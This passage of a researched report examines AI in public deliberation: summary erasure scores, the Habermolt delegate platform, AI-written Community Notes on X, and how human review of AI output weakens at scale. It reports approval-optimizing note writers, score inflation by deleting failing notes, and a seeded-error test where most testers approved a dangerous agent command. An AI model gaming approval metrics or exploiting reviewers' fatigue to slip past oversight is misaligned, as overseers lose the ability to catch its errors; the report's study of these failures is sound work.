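The scoring program is a weak point, since its scores correlated only weakly to moderately with people's own ratings, at about 0.48. For the best general-purpose model, the correlation was about 0.20. The study also had no human summarisers for comparison, so it can't show that people would have been fairer. But even *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which argues for using AI in this way, accepts that AI summaries systematically under-represent minorities.

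Citations let readers check a summary against what people said. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) reports a test in which 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle used a tool that summarises comments from council meetings and cites the originals. The share who felt that their voice was heard in local government rose from 28% to 46%, but their belief that speakers influence the council hardly changed. That seems sensible, because they had learned that other people were making their points but not whether the council listened.

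### Measuring erasure and tracing sources

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes scoring a summary by how much important criticism it leaves out:

erasure = the sum, over all important criticisms, of weight × (1 − best match)

The weight reflects how important a criticism is. The best match is the criticism's similarity to the closest clause in the summary, where 1 is a perfect match. In the paper's example, 200 people discuss city transport and 12 of them want better access for disabled people. The draft summary mentions "inclusive design" but leaves out their main demand, wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The best match between their views and the draft is 0.52, below the proposed warning level of 0.7. If their demand counts as one criticism with a weight of 0.85, the omission adds 0.85 × (1 − 0.52) = 0.41 to the erasure score.

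One of the 12 can then challenge the clause and choose among new wordings. Each participant could make three challenges per round, and those from under-represented groups could make more. If a fifth of active participants objected, the group would have to reconsider the text.

The paper also proposes recording which contributions each clause came from. A clause may resemble a comment that had no influence on it, so the software would remove the comment, write the clause again and check whether it changed. The estimated computing cost is only about $800 for 50,000 participants, but human facilitators would need more than a day to review the results.

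Nobody has yet tested this design. One weakness of the erasure score is that software might rate "the lift must take wheelchairs" and "the lift need not take wheelchairs" as a good match, because they have nearly the same words. Somebody also has to decide which criticisms are important, which gives them power over the agenda. The right to challenge looks more robust than the score, because a tenant can tell whether a summary includes her own view without reading anyone else's.

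### Habermolt, a platform for AI delegates

An AI delegate represents only one person, but it also acts on its estimate of what that person believes. *Habermolt* describes a public platform where people's AI agents deliberate for them. The platform had hosted 140 deliberations by May 2026.

Each agent first interviews its user and writes what it learns into a memory, a text document that she can read and edit. On a schedule she sets, it looks through the open deliberations, joins those where it judges that it has enough information about her views, and writes an opinion on her behalf. She can also send it to a particular deliberation, in which case it first interviews her about that topic.

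Agents can propose statements for the whole group to adopt. Every agent ranks all the statements, and a rule called the Schulze method picks the winner. Suppose nine agents rank three statements: four rank them A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B by six to three, B beats C by seven to two, and C beats A by five to four, so each statement loses to another. The Schulze method compares chains of wins, where a chain's strength is the number of agents on the winning side of its narrowest win. A's chain to C, through B, has a strength of six, while C's direct win over A has a strength of five. A's direct win over B also has a strength of six, while B's chain to A, through C, has a strength of five, so A is the winner.

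When an agent adds a new statement, the platform places it in the middle of everyone else's ranking until their agents next review it. A statement could therefore win partly through rankings that neither the users nor their agents had considered.

Users can revise anything their agent has produced, and the platform then recalculates the winner. The platform also emails users each week about the agent action that a language model rates most likely to misrepresent them. Yet of the 91 users who submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only eight revised one.

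Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied with what their agents wrote. But Low and Duys, the platform's two founders, say in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* that people don't bother to check when the outcome won't change anything. They had designed revision as an afterthought and came to think it was the part they should care about most. A binding vote on the roof would probably bring more tenants back to check. Even then, correcting an agent's memory changes only what it writes in future, so the more active the agent has been, the more old opinions its user has to fix by hand.

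### Whose views the agents express

Low and Duys also explain how an interview can steer the answer. In a deliberation on banning social media for under-15s, an agent could ask a parent how worried she is about children's mental health online, and she would lean towards a ban. If it asked whether the state should decide what teenagers do online, she would lean against one. The agent also chooses what to record and how to interpret a vague reply. The parent may then read an accurate account of what she said without realising that a different question would have led her to a different opinion.

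Agents that wrote from memory also sounded alike. On a measure where 1 means identical, their opinions in the same deliberation had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. Only 33 opinions followed an interview, so the exact difference is uncertain. But in one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Longer memories didn't make opinions more distinctive. The researchers suspect that the model's own view of a topic was replacing the information it had about the user. Low and Duys warn that an agent nobody corrects ends up representing the company that built its model.

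The winning statements tended to be bland. Two AI judges rated them as more representative of the agents' views than statements from nine other methods, but gave them only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for usability as policy. Asking one model to write something specific raised those scores to 3.9 and 2.9, although the judges disagreed about how representative the result was. The easiest statement to agree on often commits nobody to anything, so Habermolt's agents seem to have the same problem as the approval-seeking proposer.

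People may not be able to tell which agent represents them best. In an experiment in *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), people chose between an agent that followed their written instructions and one that learned from their past choices. Most picked the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were often wrong. On average, those who chose the agent that followed instructions believed it matched them better, but the agent that learned from their past choices was the better match.

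### When delegates have unequal influence

Equal votes give each tenant the same formal power, but when delegates argue before a decision, some can be more persuasive than others. Anthis, Burke and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which agents representing simulated people divided a budget among four AI safety priorities (*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, 2026). They measured each person's influence by how closely the final budget matched what that person wanted. For example, if someone wanted a 40–30–20–10 split and the group chose 25% for each priority, the match would be 80%, because a fifth of the money would have to move to make the two budgets the same.

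A person got a closer match if her agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated exact figures or spoke later in the discussion. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than the others, and those on Mistral Large had less. Exaggerating her figures also helped, but not as much as stating them honestly.

A tenant who could afford a better model might therefore get more of what she wanted, and counting votes would not reveal this. The association could give everyone the same model and word limit, but then the delegates would be more likely to make the same mistakes.

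Anthis and colleagues also tested the system with 746 real people. Participants preferred being represented by an agent to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy, but most preferred to take part themselves. Being represented by an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single AI and taking part, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But taking part meant one person talking to four AI agents, so the study doesn't show how being represented by an agent compares with joining a meeting of people.

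Delegates have other weaknesses. *Building Political Superintelligence*, an essay in favour of them, describes an experiment in which small changes to the wording of a shareholder proposal easily flipped the AI's voting advice. The essay also asks whether an agent would file a complaint against the company that controls it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) warns that one capable agent could collect a great many votes in systems where voters can pass their votes to others.

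### Simulated and fake participants

An organisation might skip delegates and simulate the public instead. In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million public comments on US federal regulations and compared them with language models' feedback on proposed rules. Only 18% to 30% of that feedback matched real comments. Most models agreed most with government commenters, at up to 68% of their claims, and least with labour unions, at as little as 26%. Asking a model to play a particular kind of person didn't fix this. An agency that tried out a rule on simulated citizens would mostly get views like its own.

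Simulated groups also agree too easily. When Anthis and colleagues asked their agents to write policy statements instead of dividing a budget, every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that a simulated democracy differs in kind from a real one, because language models start without the differences in perspective that make deliberation useful.

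Simulation is at least honest if the organisation discloses it, but fake participants pose as real people, and the traditional defences against them may not last. In 2017, a US consultation on internet regulation drew 25 million comments, many from campaigns that gave supporters a template. Spangher and colleagues handle such campaigns by grouping near-identical comments, which would fail if a language model worded each comment differently. Campaigns also have an incentive to try this, because agencies sometimes copy commenters' wording directly into the final rule.

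Fake participants could also influence the real ones. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) studied people and AI agents agreeing on names for abstract pictures. It concludes that a few agents can speed up agreement without redirecting it, and recommends keeping their share low where the agreement should remain people's own. Outsiders might not be able to tell that agents had influenced a consensus. The pictures had no political content, so the effect on a real dispute could be quite different.

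A few fake submissions can reverse a close vote. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* proposes flagging batches of suspiciously similar text. But this check could flag the 36 Habermolt opinions that share an opening, and miss a forger who told a model to vary its style.

### Proof of personhood

A stronger defence is proof of personhood, a check that each account belongs to a different living person, ideally without revealing who it is. A platform could rely on government documents, face or iris scans, or existing members vouching for new ones. Documents exclude people who don't have them and might let officials link a name to a vote. Nobody can replace an iris if the scan leaks. Vouching favours people with connections, and a small group can vouch for people who don't exist. Cryptography can let people prove they hold a valid credential without revealing their names, but whoever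 issues the credentials can still refuse real people or create fake ones.

A check meant to stop fake votes can distort a result as badly as the fake votes would. Suppose 10,000 residents would vote 5,200 to 4,800 for a new park. Six hundred fake votes against it would defeat it by 5,400 to 5,200. A check that stopped every fake vote but shut out one in ten of the park's supporters, and none of its opponents, would also defeat it, by 4,800 to 4,680. A platform's operators therefore need to know which real voters the check shuts out, as well as how many fake votes it stops.

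Proof of personhood also can't show whose judgement a vote reflects. A verified resident could sell her account or paste in whatever a chatbot wrote. Low and Duys say someone could send several agents into a Habermolt deliberation. A check could limit each person to one agent, but it wouldn't show whether that agent represented them accurately. A tenants' association hardly needs proof of personhood, because its members know one another and it can give each flat one vote.

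### People frame and filter too

Human chairs, parties and officials also decide which views get through, so comparing machines with perfect representation would be unfair. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) notes that a party's single stated position can hide disagreement among its members. *Lost in Translation* (2025) examined how three governments handled public comments on AI policy and found that none was truly responsive. Colombia published its final plan six days after the consultation closed, kept the draft's structure and content, and still claimed that citizens had improved it. A model that read every comment but missed some minority views might serve people better than officials who had already made up their minds.

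Delegates might also represent people who currently go unheard. Low and Duys want to use them where consulting people in person would cost too much, not to replace people already in the room. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a theoretical study of public budgeting in which artificial delegates, trained on absent voters' past behaviour, produced results in line with full turnout.

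This works only if the delegates' mistakes don't all favour the same side. Suppose 15 of 40 tenants come to a meeting and prefer firm A by nine to six, while the 25 who stay away prefer firm B by 17 to eight.

| Who votes | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 15 at the meeting | 9 | 6 |
| All 40 in person | 17 | 23 |
| The 15, plus delegates that each err one time in five | about 19 | about 21 |
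| The 15, plus delegates that vote for A on behalf of 30% of B's supporters | about 22 | about 18 |

In each of the last two rows, the delegates cast about five wrong votes. When their errors are random, the absent tenants usually still get the firm they want. When the errors all favour firm A, the result is the same as it would be without delegates, except that it appears to have everyone's support. Human representatives make mistakes too, but 25 neighbours are less likely than 25 copies of a model to all make the same one.

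Low and Duys accept that predicting what someone wants isn't the same as having her permission to act, and that people who send an agent miss the chance to sharpen their views by arguing. The association could limit both problems by counting the delegates' votes separately. If the tenants at the meeting chose one firm but the delegates' votes put the other ahead, it could ask the absent tenants themselves before signing a contract.

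## What happened when AI began writing Community Notes on X

When X announced in July 2025 that AI could write Community Notes, it told users that humans were "still in charge", according to MediaPost's *AI Chatbots To Begin Writing 'Community Notes' On X*. The first AI writer joined that September. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, calls this the world's largest live experiment in automated fact-checking. It is also the largest public test so far of letting AI make proposals that a crowd accepts or rejects.

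*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. Its six authors all work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X. The paper describes the interface through which anyone's software can submit notes, and the Community Writer, the platform's own AI, which is the interface's biggest user.

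### One note's path from post to reader

Suppose someone posts a six-year-old photograph of a flood as if it showed yesterday's storm. A reader's reply asking X's chatbot "@grok is this true?" can be enough to put the post in the largest of the four feeds that X offers to AI writers. The Community Writer then runs a model that predicts whether any note on the post would succeed, based on the post's content, its author's history and the attention it is getting.

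If the post passes, two versions of Grok research it and write up to three drafts each. One version, CN Grok, had extra training on what people had previously found helpful. Other models then choose among the drafts and reject weak ones. One predicts whether raters will like the note, and another compares it with the writer's last 100 successful notes and last 100 failed ones. A third checks screenshots of the cited sources to confirm that the flood photograph appears there.

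People see and rate the note only after that, and the bridging algorithm determines whether X shows it to everyone. Another model checks the ratings every minute and deletes notes that seem likely to fail. It can do this after only three or four ratings if the predicted chance of failure is high enough. A note generally needs about ten ratings to appear, so a few people who rate it poorly can get it deleted before most raters have seen it.

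Miller and colleagues' figures for the largest feed, covering 28 days in June 2026, show how much the software discards.

| Stage | Posts left |
|---|---|
| Posts in the feed | 682,889 |
| Posts the first model kept | 116,649 |
| Posts with a draft note | 76,787 |
| Posts with a note submitted to raters | 8,981 |
| Posts with a note that X showed to everyone | 946 |

Raters could therefore judge the Community Writer's notes on about 1.3% of these posts. Many of the others presumably needed no correction, but some did. The feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which people had written a successful note, and the first model's cut reduced that share to 55.8%. The model thus removed about a quarter of the posts in the feed where a note was worth writing, and readers still got notes on those posts because people wrote them.

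### Who writes the notes now

Across all feeds in June, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of the notes that X showed, while using 22% of ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had proposals only from AI, 30% only from people, and 28% from both.

Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that AI adds to human work. They think contributors saw the AI's note, found it helpful and saw no need to write another. That may be right, but some of those people might have written a note if the AI hadn't written one first. To find out, X could exclude AI writers from a random sample of posts and count the human notes that appeared.

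By September, when the team measured the change, the number of helpful notes per day had risen 86% since AI writers arrived. In June, the Community Writer's share was 52%, which left at most 48% for everyone else. If that split still held in September, X was showing at least 11% fewer human-written notes per day than before AI writers arrived (0.48 × 1.86 = 0.89).

AI may not have caused that, because people had begun to leave earlier. In *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), Zahra Arjmandi-Lari, Alexios Mantzarlis and Tom Stafford studied how many note writers stay active. Mantzarlis reports in Indicator that 63% of those who joined in the first half of 2023 were still active six months after their first note, compared with 44% of those who joined in the second half of 2024. The team also compared writers whose first note scored just above the threshold for publication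 with those whose first note fell just short. Publication made people about 5% more likely to write again. The effect is small and the study had not been peer reviewed, but it suggests how AI could speed up the decline. AI writers add notes to the queue without rating any, so people's notes may wait longer to be rated and more people may stop writing them.

Up to March 2026, there was little sign that AI was driving people away from writing notes. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think tank's analysis of 423,915 notes, found that people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February. The biggest change came later, in AI's share of helpful notes. That share was about 18% in January, according to Indicator, and 53.6% by mid-May, according to *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, a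 public tracker whose figure includes notes that people helped an AI to revise.

Indicator also reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May, and described the power as passing to "a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers". Miller and colleagues' figures suggest otherwise, since most AI notes in June came from X's own AI writer, which runs several accounts. X's stated principle is that users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes appear. Users still have the final say, but X's software now writes about half of the notes they approve.

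The Community Writer gets the same feeds and submission limits as outside developers' AI writers, and its code is public. Outside developers may still struggle to match it because X forbids them to use X content to train frontier models, whereas CN Grok is a version of Grok trained on Community Notes data. Of the 65 accounts that began the entry process, 32 submitted a note to raters, and 19 of those are still active.

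### Why studies disagree about whether AI notes do better

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people wrote on the same posts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies notes that people and AI revise together, but also gives success rates for ordinary notes. The two papers' raw results point in opposite directions.

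| Analysis | AI notes shown | Human notes shown | Which human notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% | Those on the same posts |
| R Street Institute | 18.0% | 8.9% | All |
| De and colleagues | 14.1% | 9.0% | All since February 2026 |

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of posts. AI writers can write only about posts that readers have flagged, while people can write about any post, including spam and posts that hardly anyone will see. On the posts in Li and Bakker's study, people's notes succeeded 18.0% of the time, about twice the human rate across the whole site and the same as the AI rate that R Street reports. So AI's two-to-one lead in R Street's figures may be due more to the choice of posts than to the quality of the notes.

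Li and Bakker's raw comparison has the opposite bias, against the AI notes. Their AI writer had to wait for readers to flag a post, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes came first. The typical human note collected 51 ratings and the typical AI note 22, and X's algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. To correct for this, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. The share of notes that would have appeared was also slightly higher for AI (2.4% against 1.9%), but that gap could easily be due to chance.

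When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, the ratings were equal in 71% of pairs. The AI note did better in 15.8% and the human note in 13.2%, a real but very modest lead for AI notes. Li and Bakker are right that AI notes appealed across the political spectrum, but the appeal was uneven. On a scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

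R Street prefers to measure the share of favourable verdicts among notes that received a final verdict. AI notes scored 88.8% and human notes 68.5%. R Street argues that this measure isolates quality because it leaves out notes that never got enough ratings. But it also leaves out notes that stalled because only one political side liked them, which the bridging algorithm counts as a failing. Writers can also inflate their scores by deleting notes before the final verdict. A writer with 80 favourable and 20 unfavourable verdicts scores 80%, but would have scored 94% if it had deleted 15 of the failures in time. It's unclear how often AI writers did this during the seven months R Street studied.

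These results may already be out of date. Li and Bakker's AI writer used GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast, which are both well behind current models, and AI writers now get posts much sooner through the larger feeds. In June, the median post was about three hours old in the largest feed and ten hours old in the smallest.

The researchers also have some ties to the platform. Li and Bakker work at MIT, and De and his colleagues at the University of Washington, but Li, Bakker, De and De's colleague Martin Saveski co-wrote the 2025 proposal for AI-written notes with three of the people who now run Community Notes. The data are public, so sceptics can check the results. Mantzarlis, whose reporting is more critical, was the founding director of the International Fact-Checking Network. Meta replaced its programme with the network's members in the United States with a Community Notes system.

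### When people can ask for changes

In February 2026, X began letting people influence the text of AI-written notes as well as rate them. An established note writer can flag a post, which prompts Grok to draft a "collaborative note". Contributors then suggest changes that Grok may adopt in a new version. De and colleagues studied all 19,146 versions that appeared up to 5 May.

The suggestions helped. Final versions scored higher than first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. But Grok selects which suggestions to use. It acted on 37.7% of criticisms of sources and 31.3% of edits to the wording, but only 1.2% of comments based on the rater's values and 4% of objections to using AI at all.

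Grok also rarely acted on people's opinions about whether a post needed a note, although these made up 21.4% of suggestions. This may be a mistake, because when Grok did adopt such a suggestion, the next version's score rose by about as much as it did after a challenge to the facts. The finding rests on only 285 revisions, but it fits other evidence about what AI writers get wrong. In R Street's data, the most common complaint about unhelpful AI notes was that the note wasn't needed. One note correctly identified the origin of a meme character in a post that was only making a joke.

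Collaborative notes give people the most say over the wording, but only 1.8% have ever appeared, mainly because the process takes more of volunteers' already limited time. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, compared with 12 for an ordinary AI note and 23 for a human one. Each revision counts as a new note and needs new ratings, but only 41% of the people who rated a first version came back to rate the second. The low success rate may also reflect harder posts, since three-quarters of them had no other note.

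### Whether the raters are a rubber stamp

In all of these studies, X showed fewer than one in five AI notes, so raters don't approve everything AI proposes. But they rarely reject notes outright. In R Street's data, they rejected 2.3% of AI notes and reached no verdict on 71.5%. Some of these undecided notes were neglected. In June, 54% of all undecided notes, human and AI, had fewer than ten ratings. So the low share of AI notes shown isn't evidence that raters carefully check the notes they do rate.

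Neglect explains only some of the roughly 22,500 undecided AI notes. R Street classed 7,040 of them as short of ratings. A filter stopped the rest because their early support came mostly from one political side. Disagreement among people therefore kept thousands of AI notes from appearing, whether or not the notes were true.

There are better signs that raters can tell good notes from bad. The seven busiest AI accounts each got favourable verdicts more than 86% of the time, while two weaker ones got them only 46.2% and 31.6% of the time. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes an AI note that placed a September 2025 event after the end of Donald Trump's presidency, apparently because the model lacked information about his second term, and reports that raters kept the note off the site.

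The reason to worry is that the Community Writer optimizes for approval at every stage. Past ratings help it choose posts, train one of its writing models and filter its drafts, and it uses new ratings to decide what to delete. Miller and colleagues see this as the community guiding the AI. Their view has some merit, because the writer would gradually change if contributors started to value different things.

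But the better software gets at predicting ratings, the less the ratings affect which notes readers see. Suppose a writer produces 1,000 drafts and raters would approve 100 of them. A perfect filter would submit only those 100, and raters would approve every one. Readers would see the same notes as if people had read all 1,000 drafts, and volunteers would save a lot of time. Yet the raters' record would look the same as if they approved everything automatically, and the only job left for them would be to notice if the filter stopped matching their judgement. The Community Writer is far from this point, since about nine in ten of the posts it submitted notes on in June ended up displaying none of them.

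Training a model to win raters' approval is riskier than filtering its drafts for approval. A filter can only choose among existing drafts, but training changes how the model argues and could lead to the "helpfulness hacking" that the 2025 proposal warned about. According to The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match*, Meta's Oversight Board fears that malicious actors could deliberately tune models to favour a narrative and exploit the ratings while appearing neutral.

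The Community Writer can't keep a subject off the agenda, because any contributor can write a note on any post. In June, only people had written notes on 30% of the successfully annotated posts. If human authors keep leaving, though, more of the posts that the software skips will have no note.

### Approval is not accuracy

These figures don't measure how many AI notes are true, because a "helpful" verdict records only what raters thought. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study was published before AI writers joined.

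Li and Bakker offer some indirect evidence about the notes' accuracy. Among raters who had criticisms, similar shares called AI notes (24.0%) and human notes (22.6%) incorrect. The AI also cited websites that were more reliable on average, though a note can misreport a reliable source. In a direct test, fact-checkers would assess a random sample of published notes without knowing who wrote them.

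Raters decide which notes X displays, but a false note can do damage even if they stop it, because contributors can see it while it awaits ratings. In October 2025, an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note that wrongly claimed a new MSNBC video of a large protest in Boston was from 2017. X never published the note, but CJR reports that a screenshot of it spread and became the basis for a since-deleted tweet by Senator Ted Cruz.

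Some true notes also fail to reach helpful status. Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumours for years, built an AI writer to correct them and describes the results in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*. After a false story about one politician went viral, contributors and bots proposed more than a hundred notes on the biggest posts about it. Only about 2% had reached helpful status when she checked. NewsGuard, a firm that rates news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the false midterm claims it identified in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*.

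X's limits on AI writers make this worse. The number of notes a writer may submit each day depends on its hit rate, which is roughly the share of its notes that succeed minus the share that raters reject. At a hit rate of 5%, it may submit 15 notes a day, of which about one succeeds. At 20%, it may submit 500, of which about 100 succeed. The rule protects volunteers from having to rate too many bad notes, but it also rewards writers for avoiding subjects people disagree about. DiResta's bot has started writing about health to raise its numbers. Its notes on the causes of body odour do well, but raters respond badly to its notes saying that COVID vaccines are safe.

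## Whether human review survives speed and volume, and how to test it

X limits how many notes an AI writer may submit because volunteers can rate only so many, and any group that reviews a machine's output has the same problem. Suppose each member of a council panel spends six hours a day reviewing an AI's housing decisions, and every member sees every case. A member can spend six minutes on each case if there are 60 a day, but only 36 seconds if there are 600, which is barely enough to read a family's application, let alone check it against the council's rules.

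More members won't help if they all see everything. The panel gains time only by dividing up the cases:

minutes per case = (360 × members) / (cases × readers per case)

If ten members share 600 cases a day and three members read each case, each reader has two minutes per case. To return to six minutes per case, the group would need 30 members, or 300 if it handled 6,000 cases a day.

The panel could instead read a random 60 of the 600 carefully and let the rest through. That is a good way to estimate how often the machine is wrong, but on average it leaves nine in ten bad decisions in force. If six of the 600 are bad, there is a 53% chance that the sample contains none of them.

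### Mass sign-off in health insurance

Some organisations give a case far less than 36 seconds. ProPublica found that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's system let them reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. The denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time in total, compared with the 30,000 hours they would have taken at six minutes each.

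The dispute is still in court. In October 2026, patients suing Cigna asked a federal judge to let them represent 3 million members (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*).

Even reviewers who have enough time may defer to an algorithm if they can be disciplined for departing from it. UnitedHealth faces a lawsuit over nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, published by HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, reports that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the algorithm's estimate, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours, so even an employee who read every file closely would have almost no room to disagree.

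The lawsuit also alleges that about 90% of these denials were reversed on appeal. Only about 0.2% of patients appealed, so this figure is not the algorithm's error rate, though people often quote it that way. Out of 1,000 denials, about two were appealed and roughly two were reversed, and we don't know how many of the other 998 were wrong. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to nearly 100%. Better evidence may come from the company's own documents. In March 2026, the court ordered UnitedHealth to disclose how nH Predict works and how the company oversaw its use of AI, according to National Law Review's *Court Allows Discovery Into Insurer's Use of AI to Deny Claims* (2026).

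Insurers including UnitedHealth and Cigna say AI never denies care. In TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Stacie Sutter, who works for a company that handles hospitals' billing, accepts that this is technically true but points out that software approves the simple requests and decides which of the others a clinician sees. So the clinician sees only cases the software has already marked as doubtful.

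Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, began testing a similar arrangement in six states in January 2026. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* reports that licensed clinicians must make every decision not to pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that denial rates are too high and has sued for the programme's records. Patients can't tell from the requirement for a clinician's decision whether the clinician spends ten minutes or one second on a case.

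### Approving an AI agent's requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. A more informative figure is that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. Some may reject a plan because they want something else, even if it contains no mistake. Still, people seem much more willing to disagree with a whole plan than with a single command late in the long series needed to carry it out.

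Anthropic also ran a seeded-error test. It paid 1,053 testers to work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in a low human score, because it was arguing for an automated check to replace most of these requests. But even more motivated testers would have to do many times better for their approval to be a reliable safeguard.

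Anthropic says 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. The Decoder reports that in another Anthropic study, new users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave it more freedom.

### Twice the code, half the comments

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests (proposed changes to the code). By April 2026, monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3.

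| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People reviewing them, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of changes that no person reviewed therefore rose about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 / 0.11). The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

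He and his colleagues looked for damage and found little. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly. The researchers call the share of proposals that developers merged into the product essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality, because lenient reviewers merge more.

Either AI review now catches what people used to catch, or people never caught many of the mistakes that lead to reversals. Some damage also may not have shown up yet, since a count of reversals leaves out security holes that nobody has found and code that nobody will understand next year. He and colleagues claim only that quality didn't drop suddenly, which seems right. They also studied a single company with unlimited AI budgets.

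Studies of open-source projects disagree about how common unreviewed AI code is. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged changes made by a person working with AI had no review or comment from anyone else. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median project merged almost no changes without review. The difference may be partly because the second study calculated a separate rate for each project, so a few huge projects couldn't dominate the result.

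Projects that skipped review seemed to do so selectively, merging 69% of AI agents' changes to tests without review but only 25% of their bug fixes. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes from four of five agents drew more comments on average than changes from people. So reviewers don't always approve AI work without scrutiny, and skipping review of low-risk changes is sensible when time is short.

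Human review may have declined further at the companies building the most capable models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### What a group adds and what it dilutes

Most of this evidence concerns single reviewers. One doctor signed each denial, one tester answered each request, and He and colleagues measured whether anyone had reviewed a change, not whether several people had judged it together.

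Whether a group would do better depends mostly on its rule for stopping a proposal. Suppose five people review each command and make mistakes independently. Each catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, and wrongly objects to 3% of the safe ones.

| Who must object to stop a command | Dangerous commands stopped | Safe commands stopped |
|---|---|---|
| A single reviewer, working alone | 14% | 3% |
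| Any one of the five | 52% | 14% |
| At least three of the five | 2% | under 0.1% |

A majority vote makes weak reviewers much worse at catching dangerous commands, because it overrules the one person who noticed the danger. Letting any reviewer stop a command helps a lot, but it also holds up one safe command in seven. A panel could reduce these delays by treating a single objection as a reason to look again instead of a final refusal. If all five reviewers miss the danger for the same reason, such as the command looking routine, the panel is hardly better than one person.

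Sharing responsibility can also make each person less careful, because everyone assumes that someone else has checked. Under the table's assumptions, a panel of five in which any one member can stop a command would do no better than a single careful reviewer if each member's catch rate fell from 13.6% to about 2.9%. A drop that large is conceivable, since testers were down to 5% late in a session. In *Losing the Loop*, a commentary on military AI, Annett and Giordano (2026) rank passive oversight and diffuse responsibility among the most dangerous conditions for command, but they offer no measurements.

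The obvious remedy is making someone answerable for each case. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. A panel could record who was responsible for reading each file without revealing how anyone voted, so members could still safely disagree with the machine.

### What the law asks of overseers

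Governments have relied on human review for years without much evidence that it works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions that a machine made alone, a rule an agency could get around by having someone click "approve". Fourteen stressed that officials could use their discretion, but officials often used it badly. Police in London, for example, believed a face-recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were right, and US judges often detained defendants despite advice to release them.

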